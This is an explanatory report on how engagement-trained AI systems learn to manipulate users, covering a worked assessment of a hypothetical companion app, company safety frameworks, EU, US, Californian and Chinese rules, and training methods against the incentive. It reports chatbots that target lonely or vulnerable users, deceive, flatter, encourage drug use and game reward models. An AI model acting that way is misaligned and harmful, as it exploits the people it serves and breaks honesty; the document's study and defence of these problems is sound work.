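Harm to a few people is also hard to detect in an average. If a system lowers the wellbeing scores of only 2% of users, by 10 points each, the average falls by 0.2 points. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 × (standard deviation / effect)² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20, that comes to 16 × (20 / 0.2)² = 160,000 people per group. A trial that could recruit only the people at risk would need 16 × (20 / 10)² = 64 per group.

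Researchers should identify in advance the people who might be at risk and study them separately. The public safety tests that missed the targeting in Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot did not examine such a group separately. But a trained system may pick out people by a trait that nobody thought to check, and the more groups researchers compare, the more differences they will find by chance.

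Ethical limits are also strictest for tests on vulnerable people. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so their participants risked at most a few dollars. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* likewise warns researchers to choose probes that do users no long-term harm. The evidence is therefore weakest for the people and situations that cause the most concern.

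Simulated users avoid the ethical problem, and researchers can test much more aggressive instructions on them. But they can distort the results. In DeepMind's study, the model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, compared with 30.3% for people. For the model given only a goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think that simulated users behave differently from people in conversation. Simulations are therefore better for finding manipulative tactics than for estimating how common they are.

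### Assessing a companion app

A hypothetical companion app called Wren has two million subscribers who each pay £10 a month. The company wants to release an update that it has trained on users' behaviour.

The assessors first list everything the company rewards. Wren's reward model predicts whether the user will send another message within ten minutes, and thumbs-up ratings add to the reward. The company also tests several versions of each update and keeps the one with the most subscribers after 30 days. That choice belongs on the list because it selects between behaviours, as training does.

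Next they ask whether Wren's reply can affect its reward by changing the user's state of mind. They draw an arrow from the reply to the user's curiosity, guilt or loneliness, and another from those feelings to the next message. Because this path exists, Wren could have an incentive to influence those feelings.

The 30-day comparison makes the horizon much longer than the ten minutes the reward model covers. A version that gradually persuades people they have no other friends could get slightly fewer messages in the first week and still win after a month.

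The assessors then examine what Wren has stored about each user. Its records include a divorce, a habit of writing at 3am and a message saying that nobody else listens. Wren could use these details to treat lonely users differently, even if the company never labelled them as lonely. The assessors check how well a simple program can pick out lonely users from the same records. If the program does well, Wren probably has enough information to target them.

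They can now choose tests for each of the four quantities.

For propensity, they adapt the method of matched messages. They write 1,000 goodbyes from lonely users and 1,000 from users who differ only in having friends to see, and send them all to two versions of Wren, one trained with the engagement reward and one without. Suppose that the share of manipulative answers is as follows:

| | Lonely users | Matched users |
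|---|---|---|
| Trained with the engagement reward | 18% | 9% |
| Trained without it | 6% | 5% |

The reward adds 12 percentage points for lonely users and 4 for the others, so the targeting effect is 8 points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 12). Human experts should check a sample of the scores, particularly those for lonely users, where detectors miss the most. The assessors also simulate conversations that last for weeks. They compare Wren's answers to questions about billing and cancellation with the facts it had.

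To test a chatbot's capability to manipulate, assessors recruit adult volunteers, tell them in general terms that it may try to influence them, and measure how much longer they stay after each kind of answer. The next day, the assessors ask the volunteers whether they are glad they stayed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes two further measures for live tests, which are how many scripted manipulative messages people flag and how often they follow a recommendation that comes with one. Tactics that people seldom flag but that often get them to follow the recommendation deserve the most attention.

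The assessors measure exposure from Wren's own logs, with personal details removed. They count how many people receive such answers and how often. They look separately at lonely users and at the heaviest users, because an average across all subscribers would hide both groups.

To measure harm, the assessors run a three-month trial in which volunteers are randomly assigned either the update or the version trained without the engagement reward. They measure sleep, spending, contact with friends, and how time on the app compares with what people said they wanted at the start. Both groups then use the same neutral version for two weeks, which helps show whether changes in their habits last. People in an acute crisis should not take part, so the assessors test the update with simulated crisis messages that clinicians helped write.

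If 4,000 of those messages produce no dangerous reply, the true rate is probably below 3 in 4,000, or about one in 1,300. But if Wren has 20,000 such conversations a month, it could still give up to 15 dangerous replies in that time.

The company has to keep checking for manipulation after release. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, recommends logging interactions where manipulation is a risk, reviewing complaints about perceived manipulation, and writing down what separates legitimate from unacceptable influence. Complaints can reveal guilt trips but not tactics that users fail to notice, so Wren's company should also repeat the matched test after every update and keep a small group of consenting users on the version without the engagement reward.

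An automatic monitor will raise many false alarms. If one reply in 100 is manipulative and the monitor is right 90% of the time on both manipulative and non-manipulative replies, only about one alarm in 12 will be correct. People therefore have to review the alarms before anyone relies on the number of alarms.

The company should decide what would stop the release before it has any results, because a team that has seen retention rise will find reasons to be lenient. No experiment can supply these limits, but for Wren they might reasonably be:

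| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A confirmed reply that discourages someone in crisis from seeking help | Stop, and find the cause before any further test |
| A targeting effect above zero, with a confidence interval that excludes zero | Stop, even if average satisfaction has risen |
| Longer use than in the comparison group, together with more regret or less contact with friends | Stop, and remove the engagement reward |
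| More manipulative answers for everyone, with no measurable harm | Stop until retraining brings the rate back to that of the comparison version |
| Too few vulnerable users in the tests, or no comparison version | Delay, because the assessment is incomplete |

On the invented figures, Wren's update would fail on the second and fourth of these before a single volunteer had joined the three-month trial.

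## What must developers and platforms assess under company policies and law?

Real developers have less freedom than the company behind Wren, which could choose its own tests and its own reasons to stop a release. The makers of the most capable models publish safety policies that list the dangers they test for, and laws in Europe, the United States and China now cover feeds, companion apps or AI systems in general. The policies mostly deal with outsiders who might misuse a model to manipulate the public, while the laws deal more with what a product does to its own users.

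### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind is the only one of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with a threshold for manipulation in its main safety policy. It announced the threshold in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the current version is in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm would reasonably follow. The company calls the threshold exploratory. A lower alert level is meant to show when a model is getting close, and a model that crosses the threshold needs a written safety case before release.

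Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 people. Some talked to a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics, and the others read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. It did not change them significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and it did not come near the alert level.

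In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when it was told only to help a simulated user reach a decision. Because the model was not told to use those cues, this result is the most relevant to manipulation that a model has learned by itself. It had little effect on the assessment because DeepMind judges whether a model has reached the threshold mainly by how much the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Under the framework, a model below every threshold is an acceptable risk, however often it tries to manipulate people.

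Under its framework, DeepMind can also judge that a release adds less risk if another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This exception could apply widely to persuasion, because Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

One analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. External testers tried about 75,000 prompts on Gemini 3 Pro for DeepMind, covering subjects such as radicalisation, and found few overtly harmful replies. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model complied with almost any request to persuade, even without attempts to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never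 complied on extreme topics. DeepMind, the company with a threshold for manipulation, therefore had the model that most readily attempted it, which is possible because the threshold is based on what a model can achieve, not on what it refuses to do.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk, and OpenAI (2025) still listed it in February of that year. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), dated 15 April, tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability is now tracked only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

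OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria. The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because opinions change slowly and often change back. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

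The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but says this doesn't excuse the company from testing for it. He points to the old framework's highest level, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model would be no less dangerous because OpenAI had stopped testing for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Those tests matter here because the prosecutor models in Wei and colleagues' study began inventing far more evidence only after extra training.

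DeepMind partly shares OpenAI's reasoning. It recommends only moderate security for models that cross its manipulation threshold, because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. But it concluded that the risk was still worth tracking.

OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o less than two weeks after dropping persuasion as a risk category. Tests for that category would probably not have caught the update's flattery, because they measured how well a model could change people's minds.

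### What system cards test instead

Developers now report tests for flattery and dependence in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests in October 2025, and Anthropic reports tests of sycophancy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, has no threshold for manipulation, but its constitution for Claude forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses.

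These tests address second-order manipulation more directly than DeepMind's threshold does, but companies usually set no fixed score that would block a release, and they choose how to present the results. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz accuses Google of comparing its newest model with different predecessors on different measures so that the new model always comes out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy. The document he was reviewing, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also has about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, including external testing.

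### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans two kinds of manipulation outright, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b). Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each ban covers selling an AI system, putting it into service and using it. Regulators have to establish every element in the relevant column:

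| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | The same |
| Decision | An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | No separate requirement |
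| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or another person |

Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, which learned to encourage some users' drug-taking, is a good test of whether the bans cover manipulation that nobody intended. Despite the word "purposefully" in (a), which seems to excuse the developer, an effect on behaviour is enough without any objective, and under the Act's recitals a company need not have intended the harm. In guidelines first issued in February 2025, the European Commission also reads (a) as covering systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, including by gaming human feedback. A company that took proper steps to prevent such behaviour has a better defence if it appears anyway. The ban therefore gives developers a reason to test for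 manipulation, although it doesn't specify how.

Paragraph (b) doesn't contain the word "purposefully", but it covers only a short list of vulnerabilities. It may cover an airline chatbot that uses a passenger's poverty to sell her a worse option. Gullibility isn't on the list, and the guidelines leave out loneliness because anyone can experience it. Wren's targeting of lonely users would then have to come under (a), where a regulator must also prove that the users' ability to decide was impaired.

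The other obstacle is the requirement of significant harm. The booking assistant's deception changes what its users do, but a lost reservation seldom meets that requirement.

The shopping assistant in the previous section cost 20,000 people £5 each, which isn't significant harm to any of them. Paragraph (a) mentions harm to a group, and the scale of harm is relevant under the guidelines, so a regulator could argue that the group lost £100,000. The argument is weaker under paragraph (b), which doesn't mention harm to groups. A randomised comparison could provide evidence that the assistant changed people's decisions. It is unclear whether a court would accept many trivial losses as one significant harm, and the question is even harder for votes, where the loss isn't financial.

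### The Code of Practice

The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

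It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It places particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence people can't detect. Signatories must set measurable risk levels. These must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the Code, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to assess harmful manipulation even though their own main policies set no threshold for it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The Code is better suited than Article 5 to small effects on many people, because it covers effects on whole populations. It is less suited to an assistant that flatters its users, because the word "strategic" suggests that someone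 has a plan.

### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places a broader duty on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks from the design or working of their services, including risks to elections and to users' mental wellbeing. They must examine their recommender systems as part of this assessment, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Both duties apply regardless of intent, and a small effect on each of many people can count. Article 25 separately prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free choice, but the ban doesn't apply where consumer or data protection law already does.

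The Commission issued its first findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. It concluded provisionally that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and other features put people into "autopilot mode", that the company had neither assessed nor reduced the risks adequately, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok’s addictive design breaches EU law* quotes a campaigner who called the design "not an accident, it's a business model". The Commission doesn't have to prove that the design was a deliberate business choice. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes its vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that platforms are "responsible for the effects they can have on their users".

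On 10 July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram, as reported in Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and Stanciuc (2026), writing for The Next Web, says the fine could reach $12 billion. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports another finding against TikTok that month, on the protection of minors.

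The preliminary finding most relevant to manipulation came on 6 November. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to the ranking itself because people who watch videos about sadness or body image are shown more of them, which can worsen their state of mind. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission found the ranking gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express requests to see less of something, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed.

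Kleinberg and colleagues modelled this gap between what people do and what they want on reflection. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences and test the algorithm regularly. Earlier findings mostly concerned the features around the ranking, whereas acting on this one would change what the system optimises. The Commission did not have to show that the algorithm had learned to change anyone's tastes.

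All of these findings are preliminary. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false". It called the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission must consider the companies' replies and consult national regulators before it can issue a final decision, which can carry fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

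### American juries

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case was mainly about child exploitation and what Meta had told the public about safety.

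Jury verdicts don't bind other courts, though the Los Angeles trial was a test case for many similar claims. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to addict her. She must prove that the design harmed her in particular, so these cases are a poor remedy for small harms to millions of people.

### Companion chatbots in California and China

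California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report to the state on how they handle suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

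An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, but legislators removed that clause. The law therefore addresses some of the worst results of manipulation but not the incentive behind it. An app could comply with the law and still hint at a secret every time an adult said goodbye.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, go further, judging by the draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from designing services to addict users or replace human company, and from using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions. It also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind them to pause after two hours, and let them leave without obstruction. The last rule would cover the clingy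 replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. But to detect dependence, a provider has to collect the same information a chatbot would need to target lonely users.

### Which manipulation each rule reaches

Direct manipulation is easier to regulate because someone gains from it, and it is usually clear from the product how they gain. When an assistant misleads people to earn better ratings, no one obviously benefits, and most rules apply only if the harm is serious.

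| Rule | Direct manipulation | Second-order manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's threshold | Yes, for misuse that causes severe harm | No; a separate test of propensity carries little weight |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies | Through rules on use, outside their main frameworks | Through tests of sycophancy, usually with no fixed limit |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, if the harm is significant | Yes in principle, but the harm is often too small |
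| Code of Practice | Yes, on a large scale | Only if it adds to a large-scale risk |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, on very large platforms | In part, where a feed treats viewing time as a preference |
| US negligence claims | Yes, for a plaintiff who can prove injury | Possible on the same terms |
| California's SB 243 | Only some of its effects | Only some of its effects |
| China's rules (as drafted) | Yes, including design goals | Yes, where it leads to dependence or unreasonable decisions |

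## Which methods remove the incentive to manipulate?

The European Commission's suggestions for TikTok's ranking would change the reward, and researchers have tested several other ways to change it. Simpler remedies have had mixed results. Context swapping failed in a simulated news service, safety data and filtering did not stop some chatbots from harming users, and a penalty on dishonest tactics made models acting as prosecutors less persuasive.

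### Penalising changes in what people want

A platform that wants to avoid changing its users' tastes has to predict how a new feed would affect those tastes, then decide which changes to discourage. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for each step.

To make the prediction, the researchers train a user model on ordinary platform records of the lists of items each user saw and what she picked. These records don't show her preferences, so the researchers assume a rule that links preferences to choices. The probability that a user picks item x from a list is proportional to e^(β u·x), where u describes her preferences, u·x measures how well the item fits them, and β sets how consistently she picks what she likes. A neural network estimates her current preferences from her history, and the rule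 turns that estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network so that the model assigns a higher probability to the choices she actually made. To test a new feed, the researchers use the model to predict what she would pick from the feed's first list, add that pick to her history as if it had happened, and repeat the process for the next list.

Deciding which changes are bad is harder, so Carroll and colleagues instead name a few that they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. Another is the natural shift, meaning the way her preferences would have developed without the recommender, which they approximate with a feed that picks items at random. The distance between a feed's effect and a safe shift is

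D = Σ_t E[u_t·x_t − u_t^safe·x_t]

where x_t is the item she picks at step t, u_t is what she prefers by then, and u_t^safe is what she would have preferred under the safe shift. D is large when her picks appeal to her mainly because her preferences have changed. In the earlier example of the sensational item, 3.5 of the 7.5 clicks came from the change in the user's taste, so D is 3.5.

In training, the researchers score each pick by adding its value to the user under her current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have after a natural shift. They weight all three equally, which might not be enough to remove the incentive to manipulate in other cases. Suppose a platform adds only the initial-preference value, with weight ν, to the clicks. Over ten steps, the sensational item scores 7.5 + 4.0ν and the balanced one 5.0 + 5.0ν. The balanced item wins only if ν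 is above 2.5, so equal weights would still favour changing her preferences.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew:

| Value of the items users picked | Short-sighted feed | Long-horizon feed | Long-horizon feed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
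| By their preferences after a natural shift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon feed got the most engagement, but users got no value from it as judged by their initial preferences. The penalty cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. The higher score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers trained the penalised feed to raise exactly that score. They call the loss of engagement slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

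These feeds learned directly from the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. When Carroll and colleagues trained the feeds on the learned user model instead, the penalised feed still did far better, with a true score of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised feed's score estimated with the user model was 7.17, more than double the true figure. A platform relying on the model would have ranked the two feeds correctly but badly underestimated how much the unpenalised one distorted people's preferences.

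The simulated users followed a rule from economics under which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The researchers also designed the environment to reward manipulation, so the results don't show how much difference a penalty would make on a real platform.

### Is a random feed like being left alone?

Ideally, natural preferences would be those of someone who could see and take in everything available and who fully controlled how her preferences developed. Nobody can observe such a person, but a random feed at least stops the recommender from choosing what a user sees.

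A random feed is still a poor approximation of leaving someone alone. It draws on whatever people have posted, and years of engagement ranking may have shaped what they post, as BuzzFeed's complaint to Facebook suggests. If two-thirds of the posts are angry, about two-thirds of the feed will be too. A person without a recommender also wouldn't sit through random posts, because she could search for something, ask a friend or put the phone down.

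Random exposure also has its own effects. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, it moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the unpenalised feeds. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, random articles could polarise partisan users, and a penalty based on natural shifts would treat that polarisation as safe. The baseline can also be too strict, because it penalises a feed for introducing someone to music she comes to love. A company could add other baselines, such as a chronological feed or a group of people who have stopped using the app, and look more closely at any change that only its own ranking produces.

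### Ignoring the gain from a changed person

A penalty requires designers to say which changes are safe. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid that question. They call part of a situation delicate if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to harm by deliberate influence, and a person's political beliefs are one example. Their path-specific objective scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. If a is the action, ā is the default and Z_ā is the delicate part under the default, the system maximises

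E[U(a, Z_ā)]

instead of the ordinary reward E[U(a, Z_a)], in which Z_a is the delicate part as the action really leaves it. Changing the person then brings no reward, so the path in the causal diagram from the decision through her state of mind to the reward disappears.

In the paper's example, an agent earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path but only 1 point by a long path, because the ice cream melts in the extra time. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push him into a river. An agent trained on ordinary reward pushes him. The path-specific objective counts him as still standing on the path even after a push, so the agent gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

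This agent has no incentive to push him in, but it also has no incentive to avoid knocking him in while doing something else. A feed can have the same problem. If the user's taste stayed as it was at the start, the sensational item would earn 4.0 clicks over ten steps and the balanced one 5.0, so a feed with a path-specific objective shows the balanced item. But if her initial probability of clicking on the sensational item were 0.55, the feed would show it because she already preferred it, and her taste would still change after three showings. Adding the value under her initial preferences, as the penalty method does, wouldn't prevent this either, because those preferences also favour the sensational item.

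Farquhar and colleagues saw such side effects in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since a service may fairly earn loyalty by giving good recommendations. Their method was about as accurate as ordinary population-based training and slowed the drift in users' interests, but didn't stop it. Even a random feed caused some drift, because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see.

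The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people encounter many different influences and can think critically about them. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues casts some doubt on this, because the ranked feed shifted people's opinions, though nobody has shown that it was meant to.

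The method would also be hard to apply to real people. Designers need a causal diagram of the user, some way to observe her beliefs, and an estimate of what she would have believed under the default action. Experiments alone can't supply that estimate for effects over more than one step. Someone also has to decide which of her beliefs and desires to protect.

### Asking people after they know the outcome

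A chatbot's reward often depends on a belief the chatbot has just created. Someone who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat is guessing whether she will like what she bought, and the assistant can raise her rating by making her too hopeful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try to remove this incentive by asking for the rating later.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and some outcomes would be harmful. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the assistant's advice, and an evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing the result. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant can't improve it with a false promise. Even if the simulator makes mistakes, the assistant can't cause them by misleading the user.

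The researchers trained small Llama models to give advice on purchases, restaurants and online courses, using a larger Llama model to simulate the customers and the outcomes. Each shopping customer could learn about the features of three products only from the assistant. Training on immediate ratings raised these customers' satisfaction, but the true value of their decisions fell below zero. One assistant's answer wrongly listed two televisions as having the 8K resolution a customer needed. The version trained with hindsight gave the correct answer, that none of the televisions had it.

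Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained assistants. Participants rated the assistant after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
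| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were almost equally popular at the moment when a company would normally ask for a thumbs-up.

This is better evidence than most because real people made the decisions, but the task suited the method because whether a television has an 8K screen is a clear-cut fact. People who bought nothing also learned nothing new, so customers whom the assistant had wrongly put off buying had no reason to lower their ratings. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot exploited a similar gap when it learned to talk users out of their trips. Training on hindsight also did little to reduce sycophancy. On a separate test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation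 may miss consequences that unfold in several stages.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for asking people to judge an answer after they have had time to act on it, which would avoid relying on a simulator. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, instead of a single positive reaction. The researchers can then reward some behaviours and penalise others, which they say helps them diagnose reward hacking and train against it.

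But the person may have changed by the time they give later feedback. *Position* (2026) cites a report of a user whose speculative late-night chat grew into days of continuous conversation. The chatbot kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep, eating and grip on reality got worse. Someone in that state might well rate the chatbot more highly each day.

### Making flattery costly in training

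When a question has a known answer, developers can reward a model directly for answering correctly. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) rewards a language model for the right answer and penalizes it for following a misleading cue. The reward for correctness is necessary because a model trained only to resist influence could learn to contradict everyone. This method can't help with questions that have no known answer, such as who is right in a quarrel between friends.

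*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* instead limits how sycophantic the model can become. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the model was before RLHF, its method picks the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. This prevents RLHF from increasing sycophancy, but it doesn't remove any that was already there. The open models that Yang and colleagues examined had acquired most of their sycophancy before they were trained on preferences.

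Both methods target a known fault. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find new faults as they appear. During training, a language model periodically checks the chatbot's answers for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes penalties for them. A judge model then applies the penalties to every answer. The researchers tested this in clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained the chatbot on the reward model alone, its score from that model kept rising, but its results on external benchmarks eventually declined. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the benchmark results improved. The penalties also suppressed habits that otherwise spread to most answers and to the chatbot's written reasoning.

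However, the judge has to detect a bad habit from the text. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a filter, it missed many of the subtler harmful conversations, and a similar judge would probably miss similar cases here.

Telling a model that it has a different incentive seems to have little effect. Zaman and colleagues tried telling a model how it would be graded or rewarded without also changing the scoring, and its behaviour did not shift in any of the four tasks where they did this. A company is therefore unlikely to undo the effects of a badly chosen reward by adding a line to the chatbot's instructions saying it will be graded on honesty.

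A more careful preference model may not be enough either. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues also used Anthropic's preference model to pick the best answer from increasingly large sets of drafts. Users' raw ratings suggested that this might strongly favour disempowering answers, but it did not. Still, they warn that such models may not reliably reduce disempowerment if the judgements used to train them mostly capture momentary satisfaction. They suggest training the model to score users' empowerment as well.

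### Ranking by what people say they want

For feeds, the most widely tested alternative to engagement is to ask users. Facebook asks some people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), a small model learns to predict these ratings, so the feed can use predicted ratings for people who were never asked. Videos with high predicted ratings get a modest boost, and those with low ones move down. When the company's older rules for guessing interests identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised that to 63.2%.

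In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. These are Meta's own figures, but they suggest that a platform can sometimes give people more of what they want without losing engagement. They don't show whether Meta would keep a change that made users happier but shortened their sessions.

The wording of the question also matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports on another Meta survey, which asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 responses predicted whether people came back the next day better than surveys about whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time. Using the question in ranking improved retention in a 14-day test. The paper presents the question as a measure of long-term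 value, but people also expect to return to things they can't stop using. A company could adopt this question, say that it ranks by what users tell it, and still be optimising for retention.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop attended by people from seven platforms. It concludes that signals other than engagement have much unrealised potential, but that platforms struggle to get enough good data and to balance competing goals. Most people don't answer surveys, so Meta has to predict most of the answers.

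Surveys can narrow the gap between what people do and what they want, but they don't stop the feed from changing what people want. A feed that had turned a user into a conspiracy theorist would then get excellent ratings from that user.

### Whose preferences should count?

All these methods depend on some judgement of what is good for a person, and her own judgement may change. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whether they count a person's preferences from before the change, after it, or some combination of the two.

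An invented example shows how the methods differ. An app can either show a girl called Nina one video a day for ten days or leave her alone, which scores 0. She initially scores each video −1. Watching the first one changes her preferences, and from then on she scores each video +1. Without the app, her preferences would have stayed the same.

| Preferences that the objective uses | Score for showing all ten videos | Best policy |
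|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment (real-time reward) | −1 + 9 = 8 | Show them |
| Hers at the end (final reward) | 10 | Show them |
| Hers at the start (initial reward) | −10 | Leave her alone |
| Those she would have had without the app (natural shifts) | −10 | Leave her alone |
| Hers at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Ruled out | Leave her alone |
| Hers now, counting only the next step (myopic reward) | −1 for the first video | Leave her alone |
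| Those the designer considers correct (privileged reward) | −10 or 10 | Depends on the designer |
| All of them, and each must accept the result (ParetoUD) | Ruled out by her initial preferences | Leave her alone |

If the videos promote conspiracy theories, the first two objectives give the wrong answer. If they are maths lessons and Nina is a pupil who hates maths but comes to enjoy it, the objectives that leave her alone give the wrong answer. The numbers are identical, so no objective that relies on them alone can be right in both cases. A designer can get both right by choosing the earlier Nina in one case and the later Nina in the other, but must first decide which change is good for her.

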